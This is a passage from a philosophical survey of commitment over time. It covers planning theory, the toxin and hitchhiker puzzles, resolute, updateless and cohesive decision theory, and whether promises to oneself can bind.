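- *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* suggests that the agent should attend to her disagreement with her own past judgement. The smoker would then have to take seriously that she thought differently this morning.
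- Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution creates an additional reason to act, much as a promise does, and that this reason can survive a change of judgement. Bales and Handfield (2021) also defend the view that resolutions are reasons.

Bratman questions the first kind of answer. At the party you think your morning judgement was mistaken, so it is unclear why you should move towards it just to make your judgements agree. The smoker could reply that her craving gives her a specific reason to distrust the later judgement. But this reply relies on her earlier judgement, and it would work just as well if she had never made a resolution. The second kind of answer does give the resolution a role of its own, but it faces the bootstrapping objection again.

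### Whether following through is obedience

All these accounts give the earlier agent some influence over the later one, which can seem to threaten autonomy. Nefsky and Tenenbaum call this the problem of diachronic autonomy. In their example, you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch. When lunch comes, you seem either to obey your breakfast self or to make the earlier decision pointless.

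Some philosophers conclude that a decision must put rational pressure on the later agent, so that she has her own reason to follow through. David Velleman suggests that following through may serve the agent's autonomy, while Sarah Paul says that it preserves her ability to treat her decisions as authoritative. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that if you chose the burrito because it would be delicious, you would then be eating it partly to protect your powers of agency. They also deny that rational pressure guarantees autonomy, because a mugger gives you a strong reason to hand over your wallet without leaving you free in any meaningful sense.

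They make the same objection to using Bratman's requirement as a solution. Suppose your neighbour wants you to do his laundry and knows that you plan to clean your house thoroughly, so he scatters his dirty clothes on your floor and blocks the exits. Consistency now requires you either to wash the clothes or to give up your plan. He has used a rational requirement to manipulate you, without having to persuade you that his laundry is worth doing.

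Nefsky and Tenenbaum think the problem rests on two incompatible pictures of agency. To decide at breakfast what you yourself will do at noon, you must be one agent who exists at both times. But the breakfast decision can look like someone else's order only if you are two. If we keep the first picture, acting at noon on the breakfast decision is no more puzzling than acting on one you made a second ago.

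This answer does not show that past decisions create reasons or requirements, and Nefsky and Tenenbaum don't claim to rule out such reasons or requirements on other grounds. They say that someone who acted on a decision she now disagreed with would at best be akratic, that is, acting against her own better judgment.

### The division of deliberative labour

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, offers a different account of how a decision can guide an agent without manipulating her. He thinks an agent can delegate deliberation to herself at an earlier time, when she has the time or the information to do it well. Her decision then gives her what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls a protected reason, which combines a reason to do something with a reason to disregard other considerations. In Ferrero's version she disregards all the others and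 simply acts as she decided. The reason is valid only if four conditions hold:

1. The earlier agent did not suffer from a disqualifying defect such as irrationality.
2. The later agent is in no better position to deliberate than the earlier one was.
3. The earlier agent deliberated from the later agent's practical standpoint, meaning her basic cares, values and preferences.
4. The later agent can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated in conditions as good as the earlier ones and free of any irrationality she now suffers from.

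This avoids the dilemma about having one reason too many. The decision stands in for the merits of the case, so the agent doesn't weigh it as an extra reason, and it is still useful when the agent can't easily assess the merits again. If one of the conditions fails, the decision loses its authority.

The fourth condition also helps with temptation. An agent who is too nervous to think clearly should compare her past decision with what she would decide if she were calm, even though she would decide differently in her present state. She can often tell, without deliberating again, that she is tired, drunk or in a hurry, and this can give her grounds for trusting the earlier decision. Edward Hinchman, by contrast, bases the authority of a decision on the agent's trust in her earlier self, without requiring evidence that she would reach the same conclusion.

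Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that ordinary decisions don't meet these conditions. At noon you probably know better than you did at breakfast what you would enjoy for lunch, yet you can still autonomously get the burrito you chose at breakfast. It would also be fine to reconsider on the way, which may take very little effort. Their objection shows that Ferrero's account is too demanding as a general theory of acting on past decisions. It works better for decisions that would take a lot of time or effort to make again, or that the agent would now make badly.

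Deciding in advance may do more than save effort. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, argues that being able to settle one's future conduct makes possible activities with a new temporal structure, in which an agent takes each step as part of a larger whole and relies on herself to continue. Ferrero thinks she must therefore expect to go on approving of the activity. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly notes that someone's confidence that her resolve will hold may be part of her reason for becoming a whistle-blower or adopting a child.

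### The researcher's plan

If the researcher has learned that standard A rests on a false assumption, under the planning theory she should reconsider, and refusing to would be stubborn. She has relevant new information and no longer thinks her grounds support using A. Ferrero's second condition fails because she is now better placed to choose a test. She can still keep her higher-level plan of finding out whether the treatment works, as the law student kept hers.

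If she prefers B because it yields a publishable result, Holton's account applies most directly. Assuming she registered A partly to guard against this temptation, she should refuse to reopen the question for the sake of the result. Ferrero's second condition still holds even though she has now seen the data, because knowing which test favours her career doesn't help her judge which test is better. The no-regret condition protects her less than it protects a drinker. The drinker can expect to wake up with her old values, but a researcher whose paper has made her reputation may never regret switching.

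On most of these accounts, she can abandon A when her values have changed. Ferrero's third condition fails because she no longer deliberates from the standpoint from which she chose A. She does not break Bratman's requirement, because she no longer thinks her grounds support the plan. If the change lasts, she may well come to regret sticking with A, and Bratman accepts Sartre's thought that a new project can sometimes displace an old one. When the change is massive and irreversible, Ferrero thinks an agent can deal with her future conduct only as if it were someone else's.

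Holton's account is as hard to apply to a change of values as to a newly found flaw in A, because someone who has just seen that B favours her may sincerely come to care more about not overlooking treatments that work. If she is right to reopen the question, the planning theory does not settle whether the values she held when she chose A should still carry any weight, or what she owes to the people who have read the register.

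## The view that the plan that was best at the start should be carried out

The planning theory lets an agent drop a plan once she has good reason to reconsider it and finds something better. Defenders of resolute choice think this is too permissive, because some plans benefit an agent only if she will carry them out regardless. Much of the case for resolute choice rests on two puzzles.

### The toxin and the hitchhiker

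Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines that an eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The terms, which Mele (1992) quotes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, don't require you to drink the toxin, and you may change your mind once you have the money. Side bets and hypnosis are against the rules.

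Suppose you would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking can't change that, so either way you will be $5,000 better off if you pour the toxin away. You can work this out tonight, so if you choose afresh at every step, you already know that you won't drink. It is then hard to see how you could intend to drink, and without that intention you get nothing. Someone who reliably does what she has decided to do can form the intention, collect the million and drink, which leaves her $995,000 ahead.

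*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an online essay by Elias Schmied, gives a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert with no money on her. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they get there, but he can't make her pay once they arrive. At the cash machine she is already safe, so paying would only cost her money. If she would choose afresh at that point, she would keep the money, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves her in the desert. A traveller who would pay gets the ride and survives, though she loses $1,000.

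Many people who think the traveller should pay probably think so because she owes the driver for saving her life. That makes her case a poor test of whether rationality alone requires following through. The toxin puzzle is a better test because nobody is relying on you to drink the toxin.

### Three ways of choosing

Suppose the traveller could instead save her life by walking to a distant well, but would be left with a lasting injury. Suppose also that the driver never predicts wrongly. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for her, and she would give the same numbers in the desert and in town.

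- She walks to the well: 5
- She waits for the driver
  - He predicts that she won't pay, and drives on: 0
  - He predicts that she will pay, and takes her to town
    - She pays: 9
    - She keeps the money: 10

A myopic chooser starts whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will complete it. Waiting and then paying looks best, so she waits. The driver sees that in town she would reconsider and keep the money, so he drives on and she gets 0.

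A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and considers only plans she would complete. She knows she wouldn't pay and that the driver will know it too, so she walks to the well and gets 5. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan she can carry out, then carries it out because she adopted it. She waits, pays and gets 9. Nobody gets 10, because the driver rescues only people who will pay.

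Sophisticated choice makes sense for someone who can't trust herself to carry out a plan. Ulysses chose this way when he had himself tied to the mast. But commitment devices usually have drawbacks, and sometimes none is available. A resolute chooser carries out her original plan without them.

### Arguments for following through

Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice, defends it on practical grounds. If the traveller at the cash machine complains that paying gains her nothing, McClennen would have her remember that she is better off, even now, than she would have been as a sophisticated chooser, because she would then be injured. Her plan does not sacrifice her later self to her earlier one, since by standards she holds at both times, she does best as someone who follows through.

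David Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion. As MacIntosh (1992) reports in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, Gauthier thinks an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that best served the agent's aims when she adopted it. MacIntosh's main example is nuclear deterrence. A leader who wants as little harm as possible to anyone can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation will just kill more people. Gauthier would still consider it rational, because forming the intention was her best chance of preventing harm.

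Gauthier also states a test that gives a different result for the leader. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes him as saying that committing oneself and then following through is rational provided that the agent expects her life to go better that way than if she had made no commitment. The toxin drinker passes, since she is $995,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention, and so does the traveller who pays. The leader fails because her threat did not prevent the attack, and carrying out the threat would leave things worse than if she had never made it.

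Many philosophers doubt that you could form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses one explanation, that someone deliberating about tomorrow can form an intention only by considering reasons for the act itself. The million is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Others reply that people can sometimes rationally form an intention for the benefits of having it. Gauthier and McClennen go further and link the rationality of drinking to the rationality of intending to drink. Mele (1996) criticises this link in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

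Doing better also may not show that an agent is more rational. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's remark about a related puzzle, that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. A defender of choosing afresh could say that the billionaire likewise rewards irrationality. This begs the question against McClennen, who denies that the drinker is irrational. But McClennen has trouble explaining what she achieves by drinking, since she already has the money and would keep it even if she didn't drink.

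### Changing what you want

MacIntosh agrees that you should drink the toxin, but he thinks you should change your preferences rather than ever act against them. Tonight you want money and dislike being ill. Wanting to drink would get you the money, so your present preferences give you a reason to start wanting to drink. Tomorrow you will then drink because you prefer to.

MacIntosh argues that the new preference would not lose its point once the million arrived. You would have acquired it to get the money, but you would then want to drink for its own sake, so having the money would not make you stop wanting to. The change in your preferences should be as small as possible, so you needn't come to love nausea in general, only nausea that someone has paid you a million dollars to intend.

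Kavka had considered such revisions and called them corruptions, because the act is still bad by your original standards. MacIntosh replies that those same standards support replacing them. He also denies that the revision is like believing something for money. Rational belief has to follow the evidence, but he finds no comparable rule against changing a basic preference because the change would be useful.

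He thinks an ideally rational agent's preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage. He admits that real people may be unable to do this, and that anyone who knows she can't should not sign a contract for a house she means to buy with the million. His proposal is attractive because every choice fits the preferences the agent has when she makes it, so someone who holds the time-slice view could accept it. But it also makes the past commitment unnecessary, since an agent who now wants to drink doesn't need last night's decision as a reason.

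In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), Bratman rejects drinking the toxin but thinks that the drinker at the party can rationally stop at one glass. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain why neither of the usual answers to temptation is enough. A sophisticated chooser still gives in if she goes to the party. A strongly resolute one ranks her options as she did when she made the resolution, which seems to leave her too little to decide when she acts. Bratman uses a no-regret condition to distinguish the cases by how the agent will see her choice afterwards.

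That condition seems to imply that the traveller should keep her $1,000, because once she is safe she may well regret having paid. Gauthier would say that she should compare paying with having made no commitment, rather than with keeping the money. She is $1,000 poorer than if she had kept the money, but without the commitment she would have lost her life.

### Deciding as if the news had not arrived

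The toxin drinker and the traveller at least get something for following through. In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory, the agent may get nothing. An honest person who predicts you accurately tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so you would gladly commit to paying. But if you made no commitment and the coin has landed tails, you know you won't get the $10,000, and paying seems only to lose you $100. An agent who updates on the result gives heads no weight and refuses to pay. The predictor knows this about her, so it would have given her nothing if the coin had landed heads.

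An updateless agent pays. She ranks policies using the probabilities she had before the toss, when heads and tails were equally likely, and then does what the best policy prescribes for tails. Unlike a resolute chooser, who carries out a plan she actually adopted, she carries out the plan that it would have been best to adopt, even if she never thought about such bets in advance or made any decision or promise to herself.

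Someone can accept Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin and still refuse to pay the mugger. If she has committed to paying and the coin lands tails, she is $100 worse off than if she had never made the commitment, so paying fails the test that Mintoff quotes. To defend paying, she has to say that a payment she might have received, but didn't, is a reason to pay now.

### Cohesive decision theory

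Meacham develops a similar idea in reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who defend ordinary decision theory. They discuss a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9.

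If Eve could bind herself, she could settle on the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her reasoning is sound and that she gets into trouble because she can't bind herself. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying she would be all right in some other situation. That might excuse ordinary decision theory if every theory led her to disaster in this one, but an agent who can't bind herself could still do what she would have bound herself to do.

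He calls this cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum is over every possibility w, where ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial confidence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the value she initially gave to w. She should do whatever the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Eve may therefore stop after a hundred pieces, even if she never planned to.

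The agent can still use what she learns, because a strategy can include instructions such as "take an umbrella if it looks like rain". The researcher's best strategy when she registered her study would have been to use standard A unless one of its assumptions turned out to be false, so she can drop a flawed test and still be following that strategy. The strategy would not have let her switch whenever B gave a publishable result, since readers could not trust a register that allowed this.

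The standard arguments for resolute and updateless choice assume that the agent's values stay fixed. In the toxin puzzle, you want money and dislike illness throughout, and only your situation changes. Meacham makes the assumption explicit when he asks whether a decision theory would favour its own adoption. He considers only agents who expect to keep the same values, update by conditionalization and almost certainly follow the theory. If someone who now cares only about happiness expects to care only about money later, she may now prefer not to follow the theory later, and Meacham doesn't count this against the theory.

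A second version of his formula uses the agent's present values instead of her initial ones. The two versions could have opposite implications for the researcher who has come to care more about not overlooking treatments that work. The toxin and hitchhiker puzzles can't show which version is right, because the agent's values don't change in them.

### Following the best policy to a bad end

Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has some awkward results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even though she will probably not carry out the rest of the strategy. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home, because that is better than going and drinking.

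A more extreme objection comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case. In Schmied's version, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, which were set up by a predictor who died long ago. If you take Right, a glitter bomb goes off and you spend hours cleaning your living room. If the predictor expected you to take Right on seeing a bomb in Left, he put a live bomb in Left. Otherwise he kept Left empty. You can see a live bomb in Left. The predictor wrongly expects someone to take Right only once in a trillion trillion times.

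In advance, a policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking Right almost guarantees hours of cleaning. If you would have accepted that tiny risk to avoid the cleaning, the updateless policy is to take Left. You would then burn to death, knowing that taking Right would only have covered you in glitter. MacAskill thinks this refutes functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane", according to Schmied.

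One reader of Schmied's essay, who would not take Left, finds only one argument for it understandable, which is that you are probably a simulation the predictor is running to see what you would do. That would be a good reason if it were true, but in this version Schmied doesn't say that the predictor runs simulations, and someone who accepts that the bomb is real can't defend taking Left this way. She has to say that the policy's advantages in other cases justify burning to death in this one. Someone who pays the mugger $100 has already accepted that kind of reasoning, so if she would refuse to take Left, she needs to explain why it doesn't apply there.

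### Which earlier standpoint?

Updateless choice also depends on how well the agent understood her situation at the start. She may have had poor estimates then, or not thought of the possibility she now faces. This doesn't matter in the coin case, because she knew both outcomes and their chances. But a policy she adopted before she had thought of some danger may contain no sensible instruction for dealing with it.

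Some researchers who have tried to make updateless choice precise argue that it leaves most problems of strategy unsolved. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver waits to see what the other does and swerves when necessary, the other can exploit this by committing to drive straight on. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, before learning anything about the other that might make them back down. If both commit, they crash. Learning more would help them avoid a foolish commitment, but acting on what they learn can make them easier to exploit.

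Defenders reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since she can learn anything and still respond as her earlier self would have wanted. This protects her from dropping a good policy because of what she learns, but it doesn't help her earlier self choose a good policy when that self understands the other driver poorly.

Schmied cites an attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) to make uninformed commitments less binding, but suspects that it fails. On their approach, open-minded updatelessness, an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility asks what she would have thought at the start if she had been aware of it, then follows the policy that is best from this corrected standpoint. This deals with dangers she had not imagined. Critics say that she must still decide which of the things she learns should change her policy. Supporters answer that if she finds a specific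 reason to expect harm from continuing, stopping can be the best policy under the approach itself.

The view also leaves unclear how far back the start should be. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first opinions an agent ever had. He prefers ur-priors, the degrees of confidence she ought to have if she had no evidence, and also mentions the initial opinions of an ideal subject in her situation. These starting points can lead to different choices. Suppose the mugger replaces his coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if it is odd. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might think odd and even equally likely, and approve of paying. If the digit is in fact odd, an ideal subject who knew all of mathematics from the start would know that, and see only a loss of $100.

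### Loyalty to a past self

Schmied suggests that both sides have misdescribed the dispute. He thinks people who find it absurd to call taking Left rational could still accept much of what updateless theorists recommend, if they treated it as a way of cooperating with one's past self. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay him $100, but would not have made the threat if he had predicted that you would refuse. It would be good to have committed yourself in advance to refusing. Schmied proposes that you now make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. He would use decision theory to study which choices are rational and a separate "commitment theory" to study what this general commitment covers.

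He thinks people can make such a commitment, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before. They would come to feel that breaking it betrayed their past selves. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it in front of a live bomb.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objects that Schmied concedes too much. Dai does not want to accept that we should make our future selves irrational until someone has ruled out a better account of rationality, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. He also worries that an easier presentation of the theory could win converts now but cause confusion later. Schmied replies that one could speak of two sides of rationality. He adds that he does not ultimately believe in the reframing, because he thinks justifying these choices eventually raises metaphysical questions, such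 as whether possibilities that did not come about still matter.

Another reader asks whether he has just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he and someone else have to agree on how to split $10. Schmied calls his general commitment tautologically good, but that doesn't settle whether the reader should demand $9. Demanding $9 is good only if the other person gives in, and she may have made the same commitment.

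Actual commitments also matter more under this proposal than in updateless or cohesive decision theory. An updateless agent pays the mugger regardless of any past decision. But if the reason for paying is loyalty to a past self who made a commitment, someone who never made one has no such reason to pay.

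## The view that a commitment makes an agent answerable to itself

Schmied's proposal assumes that someone who breaks a commitment lets down her past self. People talk this way when they say they owe it to themselves to finish a degree or have promised themselves to stop smoking. If they mean it literally, a commitment can bind an agent roughly as a promise does, and breaking it wrongs the agent herself. The standard objection is that nobody can owe herself anything, because she could release herself from the obligation whenever she liked.

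### The release objection

Thomas Hobbes made the point about rulers in 1651. A sovereign who can repeal any law can free himself from whichever laws trouble him, and Hobbes concluded that he was free of them already, since "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the argument from Hobbes through Kant to the philosopher Marcus Singer, who in 1959 turned it against duties to oneself in general. Applied to promises, it runs:

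1. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it.
2. When someone makes a promise to herself, she is both of these people.
3. She can therefore release herself whenever she likes.
4. An obligation does not bind someone who can release herself from it whenever she likes.
5. A promise to oneself therefore does not bind.

Singer thought that "I promised myself" is a figure of speech for being determined to do something. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah found it odd that a secret vow should create any obligation, since someone can break it without risking censure. But some self-promises are hard to dismiss. In Allen Habib's example, a sales manager promises her team, herself included, $100 for next week's top seller. Singer would have to say that she made a real promise to everyone on the team except herself.

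### Bound until released

One reply rejects the fourth step. G. A. Cohen answered Hobbes that a law that covers the sovereign binds him until he repeals it. Connie Rosati says the same about promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, you are bound even though she could release you at any moment, so the possibility of release does not by itself free you.

In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz tests Hobbes's claim as a principle of logic. If being able to free yourself meant that you were already free, then anything you may make permissible would already be permissible. This is written ◊◊p → ◊p, where ◊ means "it is permissible that". The principle is false, because you may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bike, and could ride it to work if she agreed, but you may not ride it until you have asked.

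So a promise to oneself is at least coherent. It may still be useless, because an agent who asks herself for release can count on getting it, whereas Carol might refuse. Muñoz accepts much of this. Suppose you have promised someone a lift from the airport and know that she would happily release you if you rang. He thinks your promise gives you no reason to drive there, only a reason not to leave her waiting without ringing. In his view, a reason to do something can't depend on your going on to do it, and a reason to drive would vanish if you decided to ring instead. A duty to yourself has the same problem if you waive it by deciding to break it. Muñoz accepts that such duties exist without giving us reasons to comply, but then a promise to himself would give Sartre's gambler no reason to stay away from the table.

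Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks a duty that gives no reason is hardly a duty. Francis, a painter, destroys the masterpiece he has just finished because his brother ridicules it and he wants his brother's approval. Afterwards he blames himself. If destroying the painting cancelled his duty not to, and the duty never gave him a reason to hold back, it is hard to see what he could be blaming himself for. Singer could answer that Francis is upset about having done something foolish, which doesn't require a duty. Schaab's stronger objection is to the airport example, where your obligation lapses only if you ring first, so you break it if you just stay at home.

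### Getting release wrong

Much therefore depends on whether deciding to break a promise to yourself is enough to cancel it. Between two people, consent has to be informed, voluntary and competent, and a careless "yes" may not count. Yuliya Kanygina argues in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2022) that releasing oneself also requires the right state of mind. As Schaab reports, she requires the agent to endorse the release on reflection. On this view, a leading scientist who injects himself with an experimental drug after carefully weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough has released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a medical student who does so out of bravado has not.

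Kanygina also describes a diabetic who craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. On Kanygina's account, she has broken her promise to herself rather than cancelled it, and her later guilt seems appropriate. Holton's smoker, who tells herself that one last cigarette won't matter, is much like her. By contrast, someone who promised himself to save for a laptop, and then gets a pay rise that lets him buy it at once, can surely release himself from the promise.

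This reply fits ordinary judgements better than the others. But it doesn't make self-promises very demanding, because an agent who calmly thinks the matter over can release herself even if nothing has changed. Kyle Fruh suggests that such a release may still show a lack of "moral fiber", which is a flaw in her character rather than a broken obligation.

Paul Schofield objects that an agent who can waive her own duties is like a detainee holding the keys to her handcuffs. Schaab replies that the keys are often hard to use, and that someone who has to unlock her handcuffs before moving her hands is still under some restraint.

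### Two standpoints in one person

Schofield answers Singer that a bound agent can't always release herself, because the power to do so belongs to her at another time. He thinks a person's interests and aims give her different perspectives at different points in her life. A smoker's future self, ill with lung cancer, could legitimately demand that she stop smoking. She can't waive that demand today because she doesn't yet occupy the perspective it comes from. Baehni (2023), reviewing Schofield's book, calls him the first to offer a compelling way out of Singer's objection.

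Muñoz replies that the view would forbid having your wisdom teeth out, because you can't get advance consent from the later self who will be groggy and sore. Schofield says he has left open how much harm we may do to our later selves. But we usually may not impose an operation on one person to spare several others a series of smaller pains. As Schaab points out, Schofield needs to explain why duties to later selves are so much weaker than duties to other people.

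The view also fits commitments awkwardly, because the self who demanded them is in the past and can no longer release anyone. The man who vowed at twenty to give to a charity learned at thirty that it does harm. If he owes the vow to his twenty-year-old self, he may be justified in stopping, but nobody can release him from it, as with a promise to someone who has since died.

Schaab avoids this by placing both standpoints in the present. Someone may want to play video games as a gamer and want to work on a paper as a philosopher. As a philosopher, she can demand that she work, and she can withdraw that demand only from the same standpoint. Wanting to play isn't enough to release her, because that desire is not available from the philosopher's standpoint.

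Schaab changes Schofield's case, in which only a future self can grant release, step by step to show that such a demand could bind. First the future self can travel back in time and grant release in person, then she can grant it by telepathy, and finally the agent has both standpoints at once. Schaab thinks none of these changes weakens the obligation. Schofield would object to the last change, since a single will could then avoid the obligation.

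The most popular answer to Singer is that some duties to oneself can't be waived. Kantians, for example, derive a duty of self-respect from the value of being a person, which no decision can alter. This may work for self-respect, but commitments exist only because the agent made them. According to Muñoz, even Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, who defend unwaivable duties to oneself, concede that promises to oneself don't bind.

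### Reasons made by an act of will

According to *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Schaab 2019), Ruth Chang holds that when someone commits herself to a career in philosophy, she makes some fact about the career a reason for her to pursue it by willing that it be one. Chang's explanation does not compare commitments to promises. It also does not rely on a general principle that people should keep their commitments, because then the principle, rather than her will, would be the source of the reason.

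This sounds like the bootstrapping that Broome objected to, but Chang limits it. Willed reasons make a difference only when the agent's other reasons have "run out", meaning that they neither favour one option nor support both equally, or that they favour one but it is indeterminate how strongly. Someone torn between banking and painting could settle the matter by committing to one, but committing to a foolish act could not make it reasonable. Paula, torn between the resistance and her mother, seems to be the sort of person Chang has in mind.

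Schaab objects that Chang also lets people end their commitments by an act of will. So when Paula decides in the evening to stay at home, she seems to have withdrawn her reason for joining the resistance rather than acted against it. If she can never act against it, she can't fall short of it, and Schaab argues that a standard has to be something people can fall short of. Chang can reply that commitments have further effects, for instance that Paula's comrades may by now be expecting her. But that would be an ordinary reason, and she would have it because of her comrades rather than her commitment.

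Schaab's remedy comes from Stephen Darwall's work on the "second-person standpoint," from which people make demands on one another and answer to one another. Suppose Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. He could move because her pain is bad, which would be a reason even if she had no say. He could also move because she is entitled to demand it. This second reason depends on her authority over him, so he is accountable to her if he stays where he is, unless she waives the demand.

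According to Schaab, someone who makes a commitment addresses a demand to herself and holds herself accountable for meeting it. Failing to keep the commitment means deciding against the act while still holding herself to it. People who fail in this way often feel guilty, which Schaab takes as evidence that they were holding themselves accountable.

Being accountable involves more than having a reason. At any moment we have reasons to do many incompatible things, and it would be absurd to reproach ourselves for each one we didn't do. An obligation is a demand, and even when something outweighs it, the agent may still have to explain herself or apologise. Schaab also thinks morality limits what people can bind themselves to, because a valid demand must be justifiable to everyone. For example, committing to enslave someone doesn't create an obligation to do so.

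However, the argument shows only that commitments must involve accountability if they create reasons by will alone. A defender of the time-slice view could accept this and deny that commitments create reasons in that way. The argument also leaves open what would count as Paula waiving her demand rather than ignoring it. Schaab's later account of release helps here, but it has the odd result that by the next morning Paula would owe it to herself to keep both commitments. She committed herself to the resistance as a patriot, so guilt about her mother can't release her, and her political ideals can't release her from the evening commitment because she made it as a daughter.

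### Trusting an earlier intention

Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, describes a form of accountability to oneself that involves no debt. In his view, someone who forms an intention invites her later self to trust it, which means acting on it without deliberating again. She can sincerely make the invitation only if she can foresee a time after the act when she would not regret having accepted it. If she did regret it, she would ask herself the question in the title.

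The idea builds on Bratman's no-regret condition, but Hinchman asks whether the agent would regret having trusted her intention. He does not ask whether she would regret the act or its results, because any plan can have bad results that nobody could have foreseen. In the toxin puzzle she would regret that trust, because by the afternoon she would already have the money and could see no reason to make herself ill by acting on last night's intention.

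He also disagrees with Bratman about whose regret matters. For example, a woman who is about to join a cult that she knows will make her hate her parents might plan to spend a loving week with them first. She can obviously intend this, even though she expects to regret it for the rest of her life. On Bratman's test, that settled later regret should prevent her from forming the intention. Hinchman concludes that the relevant standpoint is one she projects from her present outlook, whether or not she ever expects to occupy it.

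Hinchman also doesn't count every reproach that the agent might later make against her earlier self. Someone embittered by age may condemn nearly everything she did when she was young, including things that made good sense at the time, which Hinchman calls self-recrimination. Regret is fair only if the earlier self had a reasonable opportunity to avoid it, and she had no such opportunity if she couldn't have foreseen what would make the trust look foolish.

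This gives Hinchman an answer to Atiyah's worry about secret vows. The sanction is an unsettling failure to recognise yourself in something you did on your own authority. He compares it to feeling accountable "in the eyes of others" when you are alone. You can learn to feel this only if someone has held you to account, but once you have learned it, you don't need an audience. Similarly, Rosati thinks that people who make promises to themselves risk losing some of their authority over themselves.

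Schaab thinks the agent owes it to her present self to keep a commitment, whereas Hinchman's test does not depend on her owing anything to the later self who looks back. It requires her to be able to make sense of her own intention, which she can't do if she expects to regret, with good reason, having trusted it. Hinchman also leaves her free to change her mind, so she goes wrong only if she fails to follow through while she still has the intention. By this standard, Sartre's gambler fails if he plays without having abandoned his resolution, but not if he first reconsiders and gives it up.

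### The researcher's private notebook

Suppose the researcher never registered her plan, but only wrote in a notebook that she would use standard A. Nobody else has read the note or is relying on it. If she has learned that A rests on a false assumption, she can release herself from the plan for a reason that matters to her as a scientist. If she could not have foreseen the flaw, she cannot fairly regret having trusted her plan.

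Schaab's account is the strictest if she prefers B because it gives a publishable result. On that account, she made the demand on herself as a scientist, and wanting to advance her career is not a scientist's reason for withdrawing it. Crossing out A in the notebook would not release her, and she would deserve her own blame even if nobody found out. Kanygina's condition protects the plan less well, because an ambitious researcher might endorse the switch after careful reflection. Hinchman would criticise her for using B while she still intended to use A, but not if she changed her mind first. If she tells her readers that she had planned to use B all along, she wrongs them, whatever she owes herself.

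If her values have changed, she is free of the commitment under Kanygina's condition, provided that she actually makes the decision and doesn't just drift into using B. Schaab's account is harder to apply. If she made the demand from her standpoint as a scientist, she still occupies that standpoint and can withdraw the demand. But Schaab ties standpoints to particular aims and interests, and she made the demand when her main aim was to avoid false alarms. If that aim defined the standpoint, she can no longer take it up, so nobody can release her.

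## The view that commitments make an agent what it is

All these accounts start with someone who is already an agent and ask why her earlier decisions should have any force for her. Some philosophers think this is the wrong place to start, because a creature whose decisions never outlasted the moment would not be an agent at all, and so would not need a reason to keep its commitments. Similarly, a chess player can ask whether to play chess, but while she is playing she doesn't need a further reason to follow the rule that bishops move diagonally.

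Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it derives standards for action from what constitutes an agent. Its defenders disagree about what that is, so each needs a separate argument that agents must be bound over time.

### Willing for one occasion only

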